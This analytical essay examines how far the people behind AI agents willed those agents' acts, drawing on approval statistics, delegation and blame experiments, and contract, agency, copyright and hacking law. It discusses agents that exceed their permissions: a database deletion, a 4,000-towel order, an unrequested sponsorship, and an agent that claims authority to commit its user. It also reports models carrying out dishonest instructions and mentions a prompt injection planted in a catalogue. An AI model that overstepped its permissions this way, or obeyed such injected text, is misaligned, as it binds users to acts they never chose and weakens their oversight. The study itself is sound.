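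An unread approval, like each of Anna's fifty clicks, shows mainly that the person wants the work to continue. Suppose a developer approves fifty-nine harmless file edits and then, without reading it, a command that deletes a database. Her last click is good evidence that she would have accepted a sixtieth edit. In effect, she has given standing permission for more edits of that kind. That permission doesn't cover the deletion, even though the log records her approval of that exact command. She may well be at fault for not reading the command, but she didn't decide to delete the database.

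The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, a much higher rate than for single commands. A plan usually describes the work in terms the reader cares about, while a single command may be hard to decipher. Approving a plan is less specific than approving each command that carries it out, but it is probably better evidence of what the person wants. This is a reason to give less weight to how specific a choice was, and more to what the person knew, when ranking acts by will.

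Many users have stopped answering prompts one at a time. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allow anything written in a given programming language, which in practice allows almost everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. These are all standing permissions, but unlike the manager who set the refund rule, users mostly grant them to avoid being interrupted.

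From 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans use the automated check unless the user has chosen otherwise. It blocks acts that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Most commands therefore move from approval to standing permission. Users can add rules, but Anthropic sets the initial limits, and someone who never opened the settings has accepted those limits only by using the product.

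A user who lets an automated check approve an AI's actions has less say over each one, but she may get more of what she wants. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful act that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users choose their own mode, so differences between them may account for part of the gap. If the check accounts for the rest, it matches users' wishes better than their own approvals do.

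### Goals that hide an instruction

An inattentive click can permit something the person never wanted. A person can also get something they want without having to ask for it. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues investigated this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, published in Nature in 2025 as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*.

In the main task, participants saw the results of die rolls and earned more money for higher reported numbers, so anyone could profit by lying. In the first study, about 600 people were divided among four arrangements, and in three of them a machine did the reporting.

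| Who reported, and how the person instructed it | Share of people who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| The person reported the rolls | About 95% |
| A machine followed the person's rules, such as "if the roll is 3, report 3" | About 75% |
| A machine learned from example data that the person selected | About half |
| A machine pursued a goal that the person set on a scale from accuracy to profit | 12% to 16% |

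Cheating rose as the instruction became less explicit. To cheat with rules, a person has to write down a lie, such as "if the roll is 3, report 6", whereas someone setting a goal only has to move a dial towards profit. The pattern also appeared in a second study, in which about 800 participants could choose whether to delegate.

These results suggest that a vague instruction is not always a sign of weak will, even though the person has settled little. In the dice game, the machine could increase profit only by reporting false numbers. Anyone who understood this and chose profit had also chosen the lies, even without specifying any. Heyneman's request was also short, but it left an agent many ways to find him a speaking slot, with or without a sponsorship. How far a person who wills a goal also wills the means seems to depend on how many means there are and whether the person knows this.

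Some participants may have moved the dial without working out what it implied. Others may have thought that an experimenter who offers a setting for profit doesn't object to its use. Either would make the goal-setters less dishonest than they appear in the table. But an office worker whose software has a slider marked "maximise revenue" could reason the same way, so the experiment may resemble ordinary life fairly well in this respect.

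In later studies, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a language model. The models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than the humans did. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. With a compliant model, a dishonest manager no longer has to worry that a clerk will refuse.

### How outsiders assign cause and blame

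People who hear about an incident afterwards form their own views about whose act it was. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, March 2026) reports five online experiments with nearly 700 people in Britain and the United States. Participants read about Henry Brown, whose conversation with a powerful AI system ends with the system hacking hundreds of bank accounts. They rated, from 0 to 100, how much each party caused the loss and how much blame each deserved.

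The first experiment, with 50 people, tested only a version in which Brown asks the system to "generate money quickly" and it decides by itself to hack the bank. On average, participants gave the AI 80 for causing the loss and Brown 42. The second experiment, with about 160 people, repeated this version and added two others. In one, Brown orders the hacking. In the other, he gives no order and only mentions that he would like money for a political campaign, and the AI, which has begun to seek power, decides to get some.

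| Average rating | Brown orders the hacking | Brown asks for money, and the AI decides to hack | The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown as cause | 82 | 51 | 48 |
| AI as cause | 62 | 80 | 78 |
| Blame for Brown | 87 | 50 | 49 |
| Blame for the AI | 47 | 74 | 73 |

Participants blamed Brown much less when the AI chose the means, but their blame didn't drop further when the AI also chose the goal. They blamed him about as much when he had merely talked about his hopes as when he had told the system to get money. Judging by this experiment, people distinguish between ordering an act and not ordering it, but they seem to give little weight to differences among the lesser degrees of will.

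The comparison across the first step has a flaw, though, because Brown's intention changes along with the AI's independence. When he orders the hacking, the text describes him as "malicious", and he plainly wants a crime. Either change could explain the higher blame.

A third experiment, with 160 people, swaps the roles. When an AI tells a human to hack the bank and the human obeys, participants blame the human more than the AI, just as they did when the human gave the order and the AI carried it out. When the AI asks only for money and the human decides to hack, participants rate the human's role in causing the loss at over 92, compared with 80 for the AI in the same position. People therefore judge humans more harshly than machines for the same conduct, which Carro and Lagnado explain by the greater freedom people attribute to humans.

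The last two experiments, again with 160 people each, added new characters. In one, a developer had either ignored the results of safety tests or never run them. Participants considered the developer about as much a cause as Brown when Brown had ordered the hacking, and about as much a cause as the AI when the AI had decided to hack. Adding the developer lowered the ratings for Brown but hardly changed those for the AI. This counts against the idea that autonomous machines leave the public with nobody to hold responsible, although it doesn't show that the public's judgments are right.

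The other experiment described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the work and a tool that carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, this change alone cut his rating as a cause from 51 to 25 and his blame from 50 to 28, even though he had typed the same words and wanted the same thing. Participants apparently spread responsibility over however many parties the story contained. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to derive degrees of will from common sense, because an agent's provider can nearly always describe it as two or more components.

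All five experiments involve a spectacular crime. None includes a user who sets limits, approves a proposal, or notices earlier misconduct and lets it continue, so they don't show how people would judge the hotel manager.

### From the laboratory to the hotel

In AuthorizationBench, the simulated user is meant to refuse every forbidden proposal, however many questions came before it. Anthropic's testers refused only about one dangerous command in seven, and fewer as the prompts accumulated. Agents that asked overstepped less often, but the difference may therefore be smaller when a real person answers. An agent that asked about every doubtful step could even make matters worse, because its user might sooner reach the point of refusing almost nothing. The evidence favours a few questions about plans or serious consequences, with enforced limits for the rest.

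It also suggests that a log alone is not enough to establish what a person willed. Readers of the log also need to know what the screen showed, how many prompts came before it, and what other ways of reaching the goal were open.

It is uncertain how well these numbers apply outside the studies, and the likely errors could make them too high or too low. The benchmark's runs lasted about five minutes and at most 35 turns. An agent that works for a month has many more chances to overstep, and may pass work to other agents. The people in the dice game played for small sums, and those who read about Henry Brown had nothing to lose. A manager with her own budget at risk has more reason to be careful, but perhaps also more to gain from staying silent.

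Unlike these participants, she can also read the accounts the next month, find the refunds she dislikes and rewrite her rule. Many people probably learn what they have permitted by seeing what an agent did and deciding whether to renew the permission. After several such rounds, a permission is likely to fit its author's will much better than any instruction in a five-minute test, provided that she does read the accounts.

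## Who is bound by a contract that an AI agent makes?

The hotel manager who dislikes last month's refunds can rewrite her rule, but she can't as easily rewrite a contract, because someone else has a stake in it. Suppose she also lets the agent restock the hotel's linen, and overnight it orders 4,000 towels at €5 each, though the hotel has never bought more than 400 at a time. The wholesaler has already sent the towels and says she agreed to the purchase, which she denies.

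### Why contract law asks about will

Many legal duties apply to people whether or not they chose them, such as a driver's duty to take care. But a duty to pay for 4,000 towels exists only if the buyer took it on. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, explains in the guide to its Model Law on Automated Contracting that contracts arise from expressions of will that the parties communicate to each other, such as an offer and an acceptance. What a party intended or knew may also matter, for instance when one of them claims to have made a mistake. If an AI agent accepts an offer that no person has read, it isn't obvious whose intentions and knowledge count.

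The wholesaler sees only the order, not the manager's will. Lawyers have long disagreed about which of the two makes a contract binding. Some hold that people are bound because they chose to be, others that they are bound because somebody else reasonably relied on what they seemed to choose. These views rarely conflict when people write their own orders, since most people mean roughly what they write, but they can conflict when an AI agent produces a clear order that nobody meant.

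### Finding a will behind the order

The simplest account treats the agent as a tool. According to the official comments to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 text that every US state except New York has adopted, a tool has no "independent volition of its own", so whoever uses it is responsible for the results. This works well for a vending machine, which repeats a price its owner fixed, but less well for the towel purchase, because nobody had settled on a number for the tool to pass on. Treating the agent as a tool establishes who must pay the wholesaler, but it doesn't explain why the manager counts as having agreed.

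Kern reports in *From Code to Consent* (2026) that the prevailing opinion in Germany also treats AI as the user's tool, and holds that people who put such a system to work show a general intention to make contracts through it. On this view, their will covers everything the system then does. This resembles a standing permission without limits. Like Calderonio's start button, it would mean that the manager willed an order for a yacht as much as an order for towels. A narrower version would cover only the kind of contracts she set the agent to make. That is truer to her will, but whether the wholesaler can hold her to a contract would then depend on an instruction he can't read.

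In *Cognitive Automata and the Law* (2009), the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor argues that the best way to understand a software agent is often to treat it as having beliefs and goals, as people do when they play against a chess program. In his view, if a user leaves a choice to the agent and doesn't review it, the agent's beliefs and goals matter legally, because the user has delegated the thinking behind the message as well as the sending of it. The agent still has no rights or duties of its own.

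Suppose the wholesaler falsely tells the agent that the towels are pure cotton. If the agent is merely a tool, it is hard to say that anyone was deceived, since the manager never read the claim. On Sartor's account, the agent was deceived, and the manager can rely on its false belief as if it were her own. It is difficult to establish what an agent believed, but courts have the same difficulty with people and judge by what they said and did.

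On the last account, whether the buyer is bound depends on what the other side could reasonably understand, not on what the buyer had in mind. English courts have applied this objective test since *Smith v Hughes* (1871), so people who behave as if they are agreeing are bound even if they privately meant something else. *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939) shows a relevant limit to the test. Sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant the same price per skin. There are about three skins to the pound, and the earlier discussions had all been about prices per skin. The court held that the buyer must have noticed the mistake and could not hold the sellers to the offer.

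The objective test best explains how courts decide, but it is not enough on its own, because it needs some conduct by a person to interpret. In the towel example, the manager's only such conduct was connecting an agent to the hotel's ordering system and leaving it running. So the test relies partly on the idea of a general intention. Kern's description of German opinion also combines the two ideas, since the buyer is bound by statements that look to the seller like a binding declaration. Under the objective test, a contract can also bind the manager to a purchase that she did not will in any of the six degrees, beyond having switched the system on, so the fact that she has to pay is poor evidence that she chose to buy.

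### The Model Law on Automated Contracting

UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to governments that December. A model law is a template that has legal force in a state only once that state enacts it, with or without changes.

Its Article 5 bars a court from treating a contract as invalid *solely* because no human reviewed what the automated system did, so the manager cannot rely on that argument alone. She can still object on any other ground that contract law recognises.

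Article 7 determines whose act the order was. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing what their systems do, that procedure applies. For example, the hotel and the wholesaler might have a framework contract under which any order with the hotel's account code counts as the hotel's, or both might trade on a platform whose rules cover attribution. Without such an agreement, the order is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".

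UNCITRAL intends this to mean the person with the strongest link to the act, judged objectively. The guide lists five factors that may help to find that person:

- who deployed the system
- who controlled its settings and the act
- who benefited from the act
- what the contract was for
- what is customary in the trade or between these parties

For the towel order, all five point to the hotel. It deployed the agent, set whatever limits there were, and would have received the towels. The software company that runs the agent on its servers has a weaker link to the order, and the hotel can still bring a claim against it. The person using the system may also be acting for somebody else. If a receptionist uses her own AI agent to order linen for the hotel, Article 7 connects the order to her, and the ordinary law of agency then determines whether it binds her employer.

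The test doesn't depend on the person's actual state of mind, so they need not have known what the system was doing. Under a further paragraph, an unexpected outcome is not enough by itself to defeat attribution. Article 7 therefore treats all six degrees of will alike. The order for 4,000 towels is attributed to the manager, just as an order she dictated word for word would be.

The guide treats the words "for that purpose" as a way to identify the right person among several. Someone who uses an agent only to compare prices could argue that the phrase also limits which acts count, because they never used the agent for the purpose of buying. Under that reading, an act outside the user's permission would often be attributed to nobody, and the rule about unexpected outcomes would have little effect. But the guide doesn't address the argument directly, so a court in a country that copied the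 text could still accept it.

### Two words the drafters avoided

The Model Law covers systems whose output nobody can predict exactly, but UNCITRAL deliberately left out the word "autonomous" to avoid suggesting that such systems have an independent will. For the same reason, the text refers to a system's "actions" rather than its "decisions". On this view, the system produces the outcome of a decision-making process that some person has put to use.

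The Model Law calls an agent's output an action rather than a decision, so that the act can belong only to people. If the law said that the agent had decided to buy the towels, the manager could argue that the will behind the order was the agent's and not hers. Since an agent can't own towels or owe money, there would then be no buyer. This wording is a choice about how to run a system of contracts and doesn't settle the philosophical question, so someone who agrees with Sartor that agents have something like beliefs can still accept every article of the Model Law.

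The drafters also considered a rule for determining a person's state of mind when a machine made the contract. One suggestion was to look at how the person designed the system and the circumstances in which they put it into operation. The drafters dropped the idea because legal systems differ too much in how they treat intention and knowledge, and left the matter to judges.

### When the act surprises its owner

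Attribution under Article 7 doesn't guarantee that the wholesaler can enforce the order. Article 8, which states may adopt or leave out, stops the other party from relying on an act if two conditions are met:

1. The party whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the act.
2. The other party knew, or ought to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

The first condition is objective and concerns what the manager could reasonably have expected when the agent placed the order, given the type of transaction, the purpose of the contract and the parties' past dealings. During the drafting, delegates described an unexpected act as one that, if known from the start, would have led the party to refuse the contract or insist on fundamentally different terms. The order for 4,000 towels fits that description, because the manager would certainly have refused it.

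The first condition of Article 8 must concern whether the particular act, or at least that kind of act, was unexpected. A wholesaler might argue that nothing an AI agent does is unexpected, because everyone knows that AI agents do strange things. But UNCITRAL aimed the article mainly at systems that are unpredictable by nature. If general awareness of their unpredictability were enough to fail the condition, the article would never protect the people it was written for.

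The two towel cases differ on the second condition. If the wholesaler has supplied this hotel for years and never sold it more than 400 towels, he ought to have known that something was wrong, and he can't hold the manager to the order. If he is new to the hotel and often sells thousands of towels to large chains, he had no reason to suspect anything, and the order stands. The manager's will was the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on what the wholesaler could see, as it did for the buyer of the hare skins.

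Article 8 also covers programming errors and interference by third parties, so it could apply to a prompt injection hidden in a supplier's catalogue. If the wholesaler planted the text, the second condition is easy to meet. If a stranger planted it and the wholesaler is innocent, the manager bears the loss because, by default, people who trade through automated systems take the risk of what those systems do.

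A reasonable objection to Article 8 is that it gives the hotel an extra defence because the hotel replaced a clerk with software. If a clerk had typed 4,000 instead of 400, the hotel would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. UNCITRAL's texts on electronic commerce generally try to apply the same rules to a contract whatever medium the parties used, and UNCITRAL acknowledges that Article 8 departs from this approach. Some delegates thought that existing law could handle surprises and that a special rule might interfere with it, while others thought that some countries would find one useful. They compromised by making the article optional.

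Under Article 10, which is not optional, a party that breaks a legal rule can't escape the consequences solely because it used an automated system, unless another law provides otherwise. This includes breaking a contract. If the hotel's agent cancels a reservation that the hotel had promised to honour, the guest has the same claim as if the receptionist had cancelled it.

### Has any state enacted it?

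No state appears to have adopted this model law. UNCITRAL's (2026) overview of enactments, issued on 1 September, has columns for eleven other model laws but not for this one, which suggests that no state had reported adopting it. UNCITRAL (2026) counted six enactments in 2025, all of older texts. Kern also found no national adoption to study.

In May 2026 the Parliament of Mauritius passed *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026*, under which a contract between two automated systems is not invalid solely because no person reviewed it. The Act replaces the term "electronic agent" in the earlier legislation with "automated message system". It adds no rule on whom a system's actions are attributed to, or on what happens when a system does something unexpected. It lets people withdraw a typing error that they make when dealing with someone else's automated system, if the system gave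 them no chance to correct it. This can help a guest who accidentally books ten rooms on a hotel's website, but not a hotel whose own agent orders too many towels. The Act takes effect only when the government proclaims a date.

More jurisdictions may enact this model law. In September 2025, the Commonwealth adopted a template that should make it easier for member states to take up UNCITRAL's newer model laws, including this one, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. At its July 2026 session, UNCITRAL also decided on further work on automated contracting.

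Differences between countries' laws matter because many of these contracts cross borders. Kern explains that a party can sometimes invoke the law of its own country to argue that it never agreed to a contract. An order that binds the hotel under the wholesaler's law might therefore not bind it under the hotel's own law. Two countries could also both recognise contracts made by AI agents but disagree about who is responsible when an agent does something unexpected. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, has its own law on trading through modern technology, which, according to Kern, makes the business owner responsible for what the technology does.

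### Agreeing on surprises in advance

Businesses can set their own rules by contract without waiting for legislators. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, offer terms that two companies could put into a framework contract or a trading platform could put into its rules. They are drafting the terms for the European Law Institute (ELI), a body that proposes improvements to European law, together with UNCITRAL. The institute has not yet approved the draft, which dates from 28 May 2026.

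The draft has three alternative definitions of an "unexpected outcome". The first compares the act with the limits in the contract, the second with what the parties could reasonably expect, and the third with the limits the user set in the system. Suppose the hotel's framework contract allows orders of up to 5,000 towels and lets each customer set a lower limit, and the manager sets hers at 500. An order for 4,000 is within the contract's limit but above hers, so it is unexpected under the third definition but not under the first. Under the second, the parties would look at the hotel's past orders to decide whether they could reasonably have expected it.

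The third definition follows the manager's will most closely but gives the wholesaler the least security, because he may be unable to see her settings. The first definition gives him the most security. Another term requires users to make their settings match the limits in the contract. A manager who forgot to set a required limit would then be in breach, so giving permission carelessly would wrong the other party as well as put her at risk.

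The draft also has four versions of what happens after a surprise:

| Version | Effect on the party whose system acted |
|---|---|
| A | The act doesn't bind that party |
| B | That party can object promptly, and both sides may then agree that the act doesn't bind it |
| C | The act doesn't bind that party, which must promptly give notice, but it can choose to accept the act instead |
| D | The act doesn't bind that party if it gives prompt notice, but binds it otherwise |

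Version B gives the manager little more than a right to ask, since the wholesaler can refuse. Version C is generous to her, perhaps too generous, because she can accept the order if the price of towels rises the next morning and reject it if the price falls. Requiring prompt notice limits this advantage but doesn't remove it. Version D treats her silence as acceptance. She can easily object if she reads what her agent has ordered, and an order outside the agent's permission becomes binding at about the point where her not objecting begins to look like toleration.

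### Electronic agents in the United States

American legislators dealt with automated contracts a quarter century before the Model Law. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate acts or respond to messages without a person's review. Under the Act, two electronic agents can make a contract even if nobody knew what they did or what terms they reached. A federal statute, the E-SIGN Act of 2000, similarly forbids courts to reject a contract solely because an electronic agent was involved in making it, as long as the agent's act is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

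Much depends on that condition, but the federal statute doesn't explain when an act is attributable to a person. Under the uniform act, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comments include the acts of the person's electronic agent because the agent is the person's tool. This is close to Article 7, but neither statute has anything like Article 8. The uniform act's rule on errors, like the one in Mauritius, protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. An American hotel whose own agent orders too many towels would have to rely on the general law of mistake.

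The comments acknowledged that programs might one day learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and they allowed courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

### What the programmer knew

The best-known judgment on contracts between machines is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded there with software that placed orders without human involvement. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine cut its platform off from outside price data, and the number of available orders fell. B2C2's program couldn't find enough prices, so it used a preset price of 10 bitcoin per unit of the cryptocurrency ether, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's platform, which was automatically closing out other customers' positions, bought ether from B2C2 at that price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309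 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake, because the customers on the other side would never have agreed to such prices. The majority held that these customers were mistaken about how the platform would behave, not about a term of the contract. No human at B2C2 had known about the trades as they happened, so to decide whether B2C2 had known of any mistake, the majority looked to Maxime Boonen, the director who had written the program. They asked whether he had set the fallback price knowing that only somebody making a mistake would accept it, and intending to take advantage of that. They considered his knowledge from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They found that he had no such knowledge or intention, and B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have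 let the trades be undone, because any reasonable trader who learned the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's approach suited the facts. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always led to the same output, so Boonen's choices determined what it would do. He also worked for the company that made the trades. With a modern AI agent, the programmers work for the provider and have never heard of the hotel, while the manager who gave the instruction did no programming. A court could treat her instruction as the program and ask what she knew when she wrote it. But it couldn't say that a person who writes "restock the linen" foresaw much about the prices an agent might pay.

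The case is harder if the agent notices the mistake. Suppose a wholesaler lists towels at €0.05 instead of €5, and the manager's agent writes in its log that the price is almost certainly a misplaced decimal point, then orders 400. A human buyer who thought that would be in the same position as the buyer of the hare skins. But if only human knowledge counts, nobody knew of the mistake, and the manager keeps 400 towels for €20 unless the court decides that she ought to have known. Sartor's account gives the better result. The manager left it to the agent to judge the price, so she should have to accept its whole judgement, including that the price was probably a mistake. Mance's test would give the same result without requiring any view about what software can know.

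### Authority

The law has had rules for centuries on contracts made through human agents. These rules rest on the agent's authority, which comes in two main forms. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of US law, defines actual authority by what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. A purchasing clerk told by the manager to restock the linen has actual authority to buy 400 towels, but not 4,000.

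Apparent authority depends on what the outsider believes. If the manager's own words or conduct lead the wholesaler to reasonably believe that the clerk may place large orders, the order binds the hotel, even if she had privately told the clerk to spend no more than €2,000. Giving him the title "head of purchasing" can create such a belief. The clerk can't create this authority alone, so if he merely claims that he may buy whatever he likes, the wholesaler relies on the claim at his own risk.

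If the order was placed without either kind of authority, it binds the hotel only if the manager ratifies it, which means adopting it afterwards. She can do so in words or by conduct, such as putting the towels in the bedrooms. She must know the important facts, and she can't ratify only part of the transaction.

These rules reflect degrees of will much better than Article 7 does. Actual authority resembles the scope of a standing permission, and through ratification a person makes afterwards a choice that was missing at the time. However, the rules do not apply directly to AI agents, because the Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent. This distinction matters because several of the rules assume that the agent is a person.

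Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and people disagree about whether an AI agent believes anything. This may be the easiest problem to fix, because a court could instead ask what a reasonable assistant would have understood the instruction to mean. The human and the language model that judged the runs in AuthorizationBench had to answer roughly the same question.

Apparent authority depends on what people in a given position can usually do. Wholesalers know roughly what a head of purchasing may sign, but they have no comparable understanding of what an AI agent with access to the hotel's email may sign. Often the outsider doesn't know that an agent is involved. An email from the manager's account then looks like her own words, so the question becomes what she appeared to say rather than what someone else may say for her.

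The third gap concerns the remedy. A human agent who exceeds his authority is generally liable to the outsider for claiming authority he didn't have, so the wholesaler can sue the clerk. An AI agent has no money and can't be sued. If the hotel isn't bound either, the wholesaler has no one to sue, except perhaps the AI provider.

This gap helps to justify the Model Law's different starting point. The hotel is not bound by an unauthorised clerk's order for towels unless its own conduct misled the wholesaler, whereas it is bound by an AI agent's order unless the wholesaler had reason to suspect that the hotel would not expect the order. If neither side misled or warned the other, the hotel is better off when the clerk placed the order. Someone has to bear the loss, and the hotel could at least have set a limit on the agent's orders, though the result seems harsh towards people who use AI agents.

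### The Davos sponsorship

Heyneman's agent accepted a sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs while he slept. Neither Switzerland nor the United States appears to have enacted the Model Law, so applying it to the Davos case tests the rule but doesn't predict how a court would decide. Nobody has reported exactly what the businessman on the other side knew, so the rule has to be applied to different possible versions of the facts.

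Under Article 7, the acceptance was Heyneman's because no agreed procedure existed and he was the one using the agent. His surprise makes no difference at this stage. Whether he meets the first condition of Article 8 is arguable. He had asked for a speaking slot or some meetings, and he would have refused the sponsorship had he known of it, but access to Davos often costs money, and he apparently set no limit. If he meets the condition, the rest depends on the businessman.

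In the first version, the emails look as if Heyneman wrote them. A corporate sponsorship at that price is not unusual in Davos, so the businessman has no reason to suspect that the deal will surprise Heyneman. Article 8 doesn't help Heyneman. Apparent authority is barely relevant, since there seems to be no intermediary, and the objective test would probably bind him too.

In the second version, the messages carry the signature of an AI assistant, and the businessman knows nothing else. The signature alone can't satisfy the second condition of Article 8. If it did, nobody could safely contract with a system openly identified as AI, and users would have a reason to hide their agents. So Heyneman is probably still bound under the Model Law. He has a better chance of avoiding the contract under the rules on apparent authority, because he has only let an assistant write on his behalf, and a careful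 seller might not take that as permission for it to spend 24,000 francs without any word from Heyneman himself.

The gap widens if the assistant adds that it has authority to commit Heyneman. A human assistant's claim to have authority would have no effect without some support from Heyneman. But the Model Law also covers messages sent during negotiations, so under Article 7 the AI's claim is Heyneman's own act. He would in effect have confirmed his agent's authority while asleep. This is perhaps the least attractive result of treating everything an agent writes as its user's words. A court could avoid it by holding that a seller who knows he is dealing with software should check such a claim before relying on it for a large sum.

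In the third version, the agent mentions early on that Heyneman hopes for an unpaid slot and has no budget, but an hour later it accepts the sponsorship. The businessman then has good reason to know that the acceptance will surprise Heyneman. The businessman can't rely on it under Article 8, and he can't reasonably believe that the agent had authority. The same goes for a seller who realises that an agent will accept any terms and raises the price to see how far it will go.

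When Heyneman learned of the deal, he said he could not pay, which is the opposite of ratifying it. He later paid a fraction of the price, but ratification has to cover the whole transaction, so the payment looks more like a new, smaller bargain for admission. He would have ratified the deal if he had read the agent's messages, said nothing, and gone to the forum as a sponsor.

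## Does the law see the act as the user's or the provider's?

The order for 4,000 towels is more easily seen as the hotel's act than the software company's, because the hotel was going to receive the towels and the software company had no use for them. Other legal rules depend on a physical act, such as making a copy or entering a computer system. Under those rules, there is a stronger case for treating the act as the provider's, since its machines often carry out most of it. American courts have been deciding whether the user or the provider acted in such cases since the 1990s.

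### Who makes the copy?

In US copyright law, anyone who copies a protected work without permission can be a direct infringer, even if they didn't know it was protected. Courts therefore needed a test other than guilty intent to decide who had done the copying when one person's request set off another's equipment. Many use the doctrine of volitional conduct, under which a direct infringer must have done something purposeful towards that particular copy, so owning the machine isn't enough. Someone who photocopies a poem believing its copyright has expired has still acted with volition, because the doctrine doesn't require a wish to infringe.

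The doctrine began with a dispute over Scientology. Dennis Erlich, a former minister of the church turned critic, posted its founder's writings to a Usenet newsgroup, an early kind of online forum. The bulletin board he used connected to the internet through a company called Netcom, whose computers automatically copied his messages along with everyone else's. In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), a federal judge in California compared Netcom to the owner of a photocopier who lets the public use it, and held that the company had not directly infringed. But Netcom had left the messages up after the copyright owners complained, so the judge allowed a separate claim that it had knowingly contributed to Erlich's infringement. The judge thus treated Netcom's inaction after the complaint, which resembles toleration, separately from the question of who had made the copies.

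*Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), usually called *Cablevision* after the cable company, concerned a video recorder that customers operated remotely. A customer picked a programme and pressed "record", and Cablevision's system stored a separate copy for that customer on its hard drives. The federal appeals court in New York held that the customer made the copy, much as the owner of a home video recorder does. Cablevision had built the system and chosen the channels, but it had not chosen to record any particular programme.

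The judges in Cablevision contrasted asking an employee, who then decides to operate the copying machine, with commanding a system that obeys automatically and decides nothing. An AI agent doesn't fit either description well. If the hotel manager tells one to "put together some reading on lobby design" and it saves three copyrighted articles, she prompted the copying but didn't choose the articles, whereas Cablevision's customer chose which programme to record.

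Aereo let its subscribers watch broadcast television over the internet. Its system did nothing until a subscriber clicked on a programme. It then assigned that person a tiny antenna, saved a personal copy and streamed it a few seconds behind the broadcast. The Supreme Court nevertheless held, by six votes to three in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), that Aereo itself performed the programmes. The majority reasoned that Congress had rewritten copyright law in 1976 to cover cable companies that relayed broadcasts, and that Aereo was doing nearly the same thing. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, objected that only the subscribers chose what to watch.

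*When the machine gets you in trouble*, a lawyer's commentary published by internetcases, offers a more general explanation. On this account, Aereo lost because its whole system existed to produce one legally sensitive result, whereas Netcom's copies were a side effect of running a newsgroup server. This is tidier than the majority's own reasoning, but it does not easily explain *Cablevision*, where the remote recorder also existed to make the disputed copies and the court still treated them as the customer's.

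### Amazon v. Perplexity

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Suppose a shopper tells the Assistant to find toothpaste on Amazon. Going by the appeals court's description of the system, as Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) relates it, this is what happens:

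1. The shopper's browser asks Amazon's servers for a page and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the shopper's request.
3. Perplexity's servers work out the next step and tell the Assistant what to do on the page.
4. The Assistant does it, perhaps by clicking on a product, and the browser asks Amazon for the next page.

Perplexity's servers therefore steer the shopper's browser through the store without contacting Amazon themselves.

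Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the dispute centres on Perplexity's decision not to send a "user-agent string" identifying the visitor as an AI agent. The string would have let Amazon block the agent. Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter and tried technical blocks, which worked only at first. It then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian statute. The CFAA applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation.

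On 9 March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal district judge in San Francisco, granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept the Assistant out of the Amazon store. She thought the question was close. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, traces her reasoning to *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a rival social network entered Facebook with its users' permission. The appeals court held that once Facebook objected, the rival needed Facebook's permission as well as the users'. Chesney likewise accepted that the Assistant had the shopper's permission but held that it also needed Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put her order on hold before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

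On 4 August, three Ninth Circuit judges vacated the injunction. They started from the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling in *Van Buren v. United States*, in which "access" means entering a computer system or part of it. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this, which means a person, and the judges held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity is legally a person, but its servers never communicated with Amazon's, and receiving screenshots and sending instructions to the Assistant did not by themselves amount to entering. The judges concluded that the user entered Amazon's system, with the Assistant's help.

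The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity break in, which the judges thought Congress was unlikely to have wanted.

The much-discussed remark that the Assistant is a tool means only that the Assistant isn't the one who entered. It leaves open whether the shopper or Perplexity did, since both are legal persons and both direct the tool. The deciding fact was which computer contacted Amazon's.

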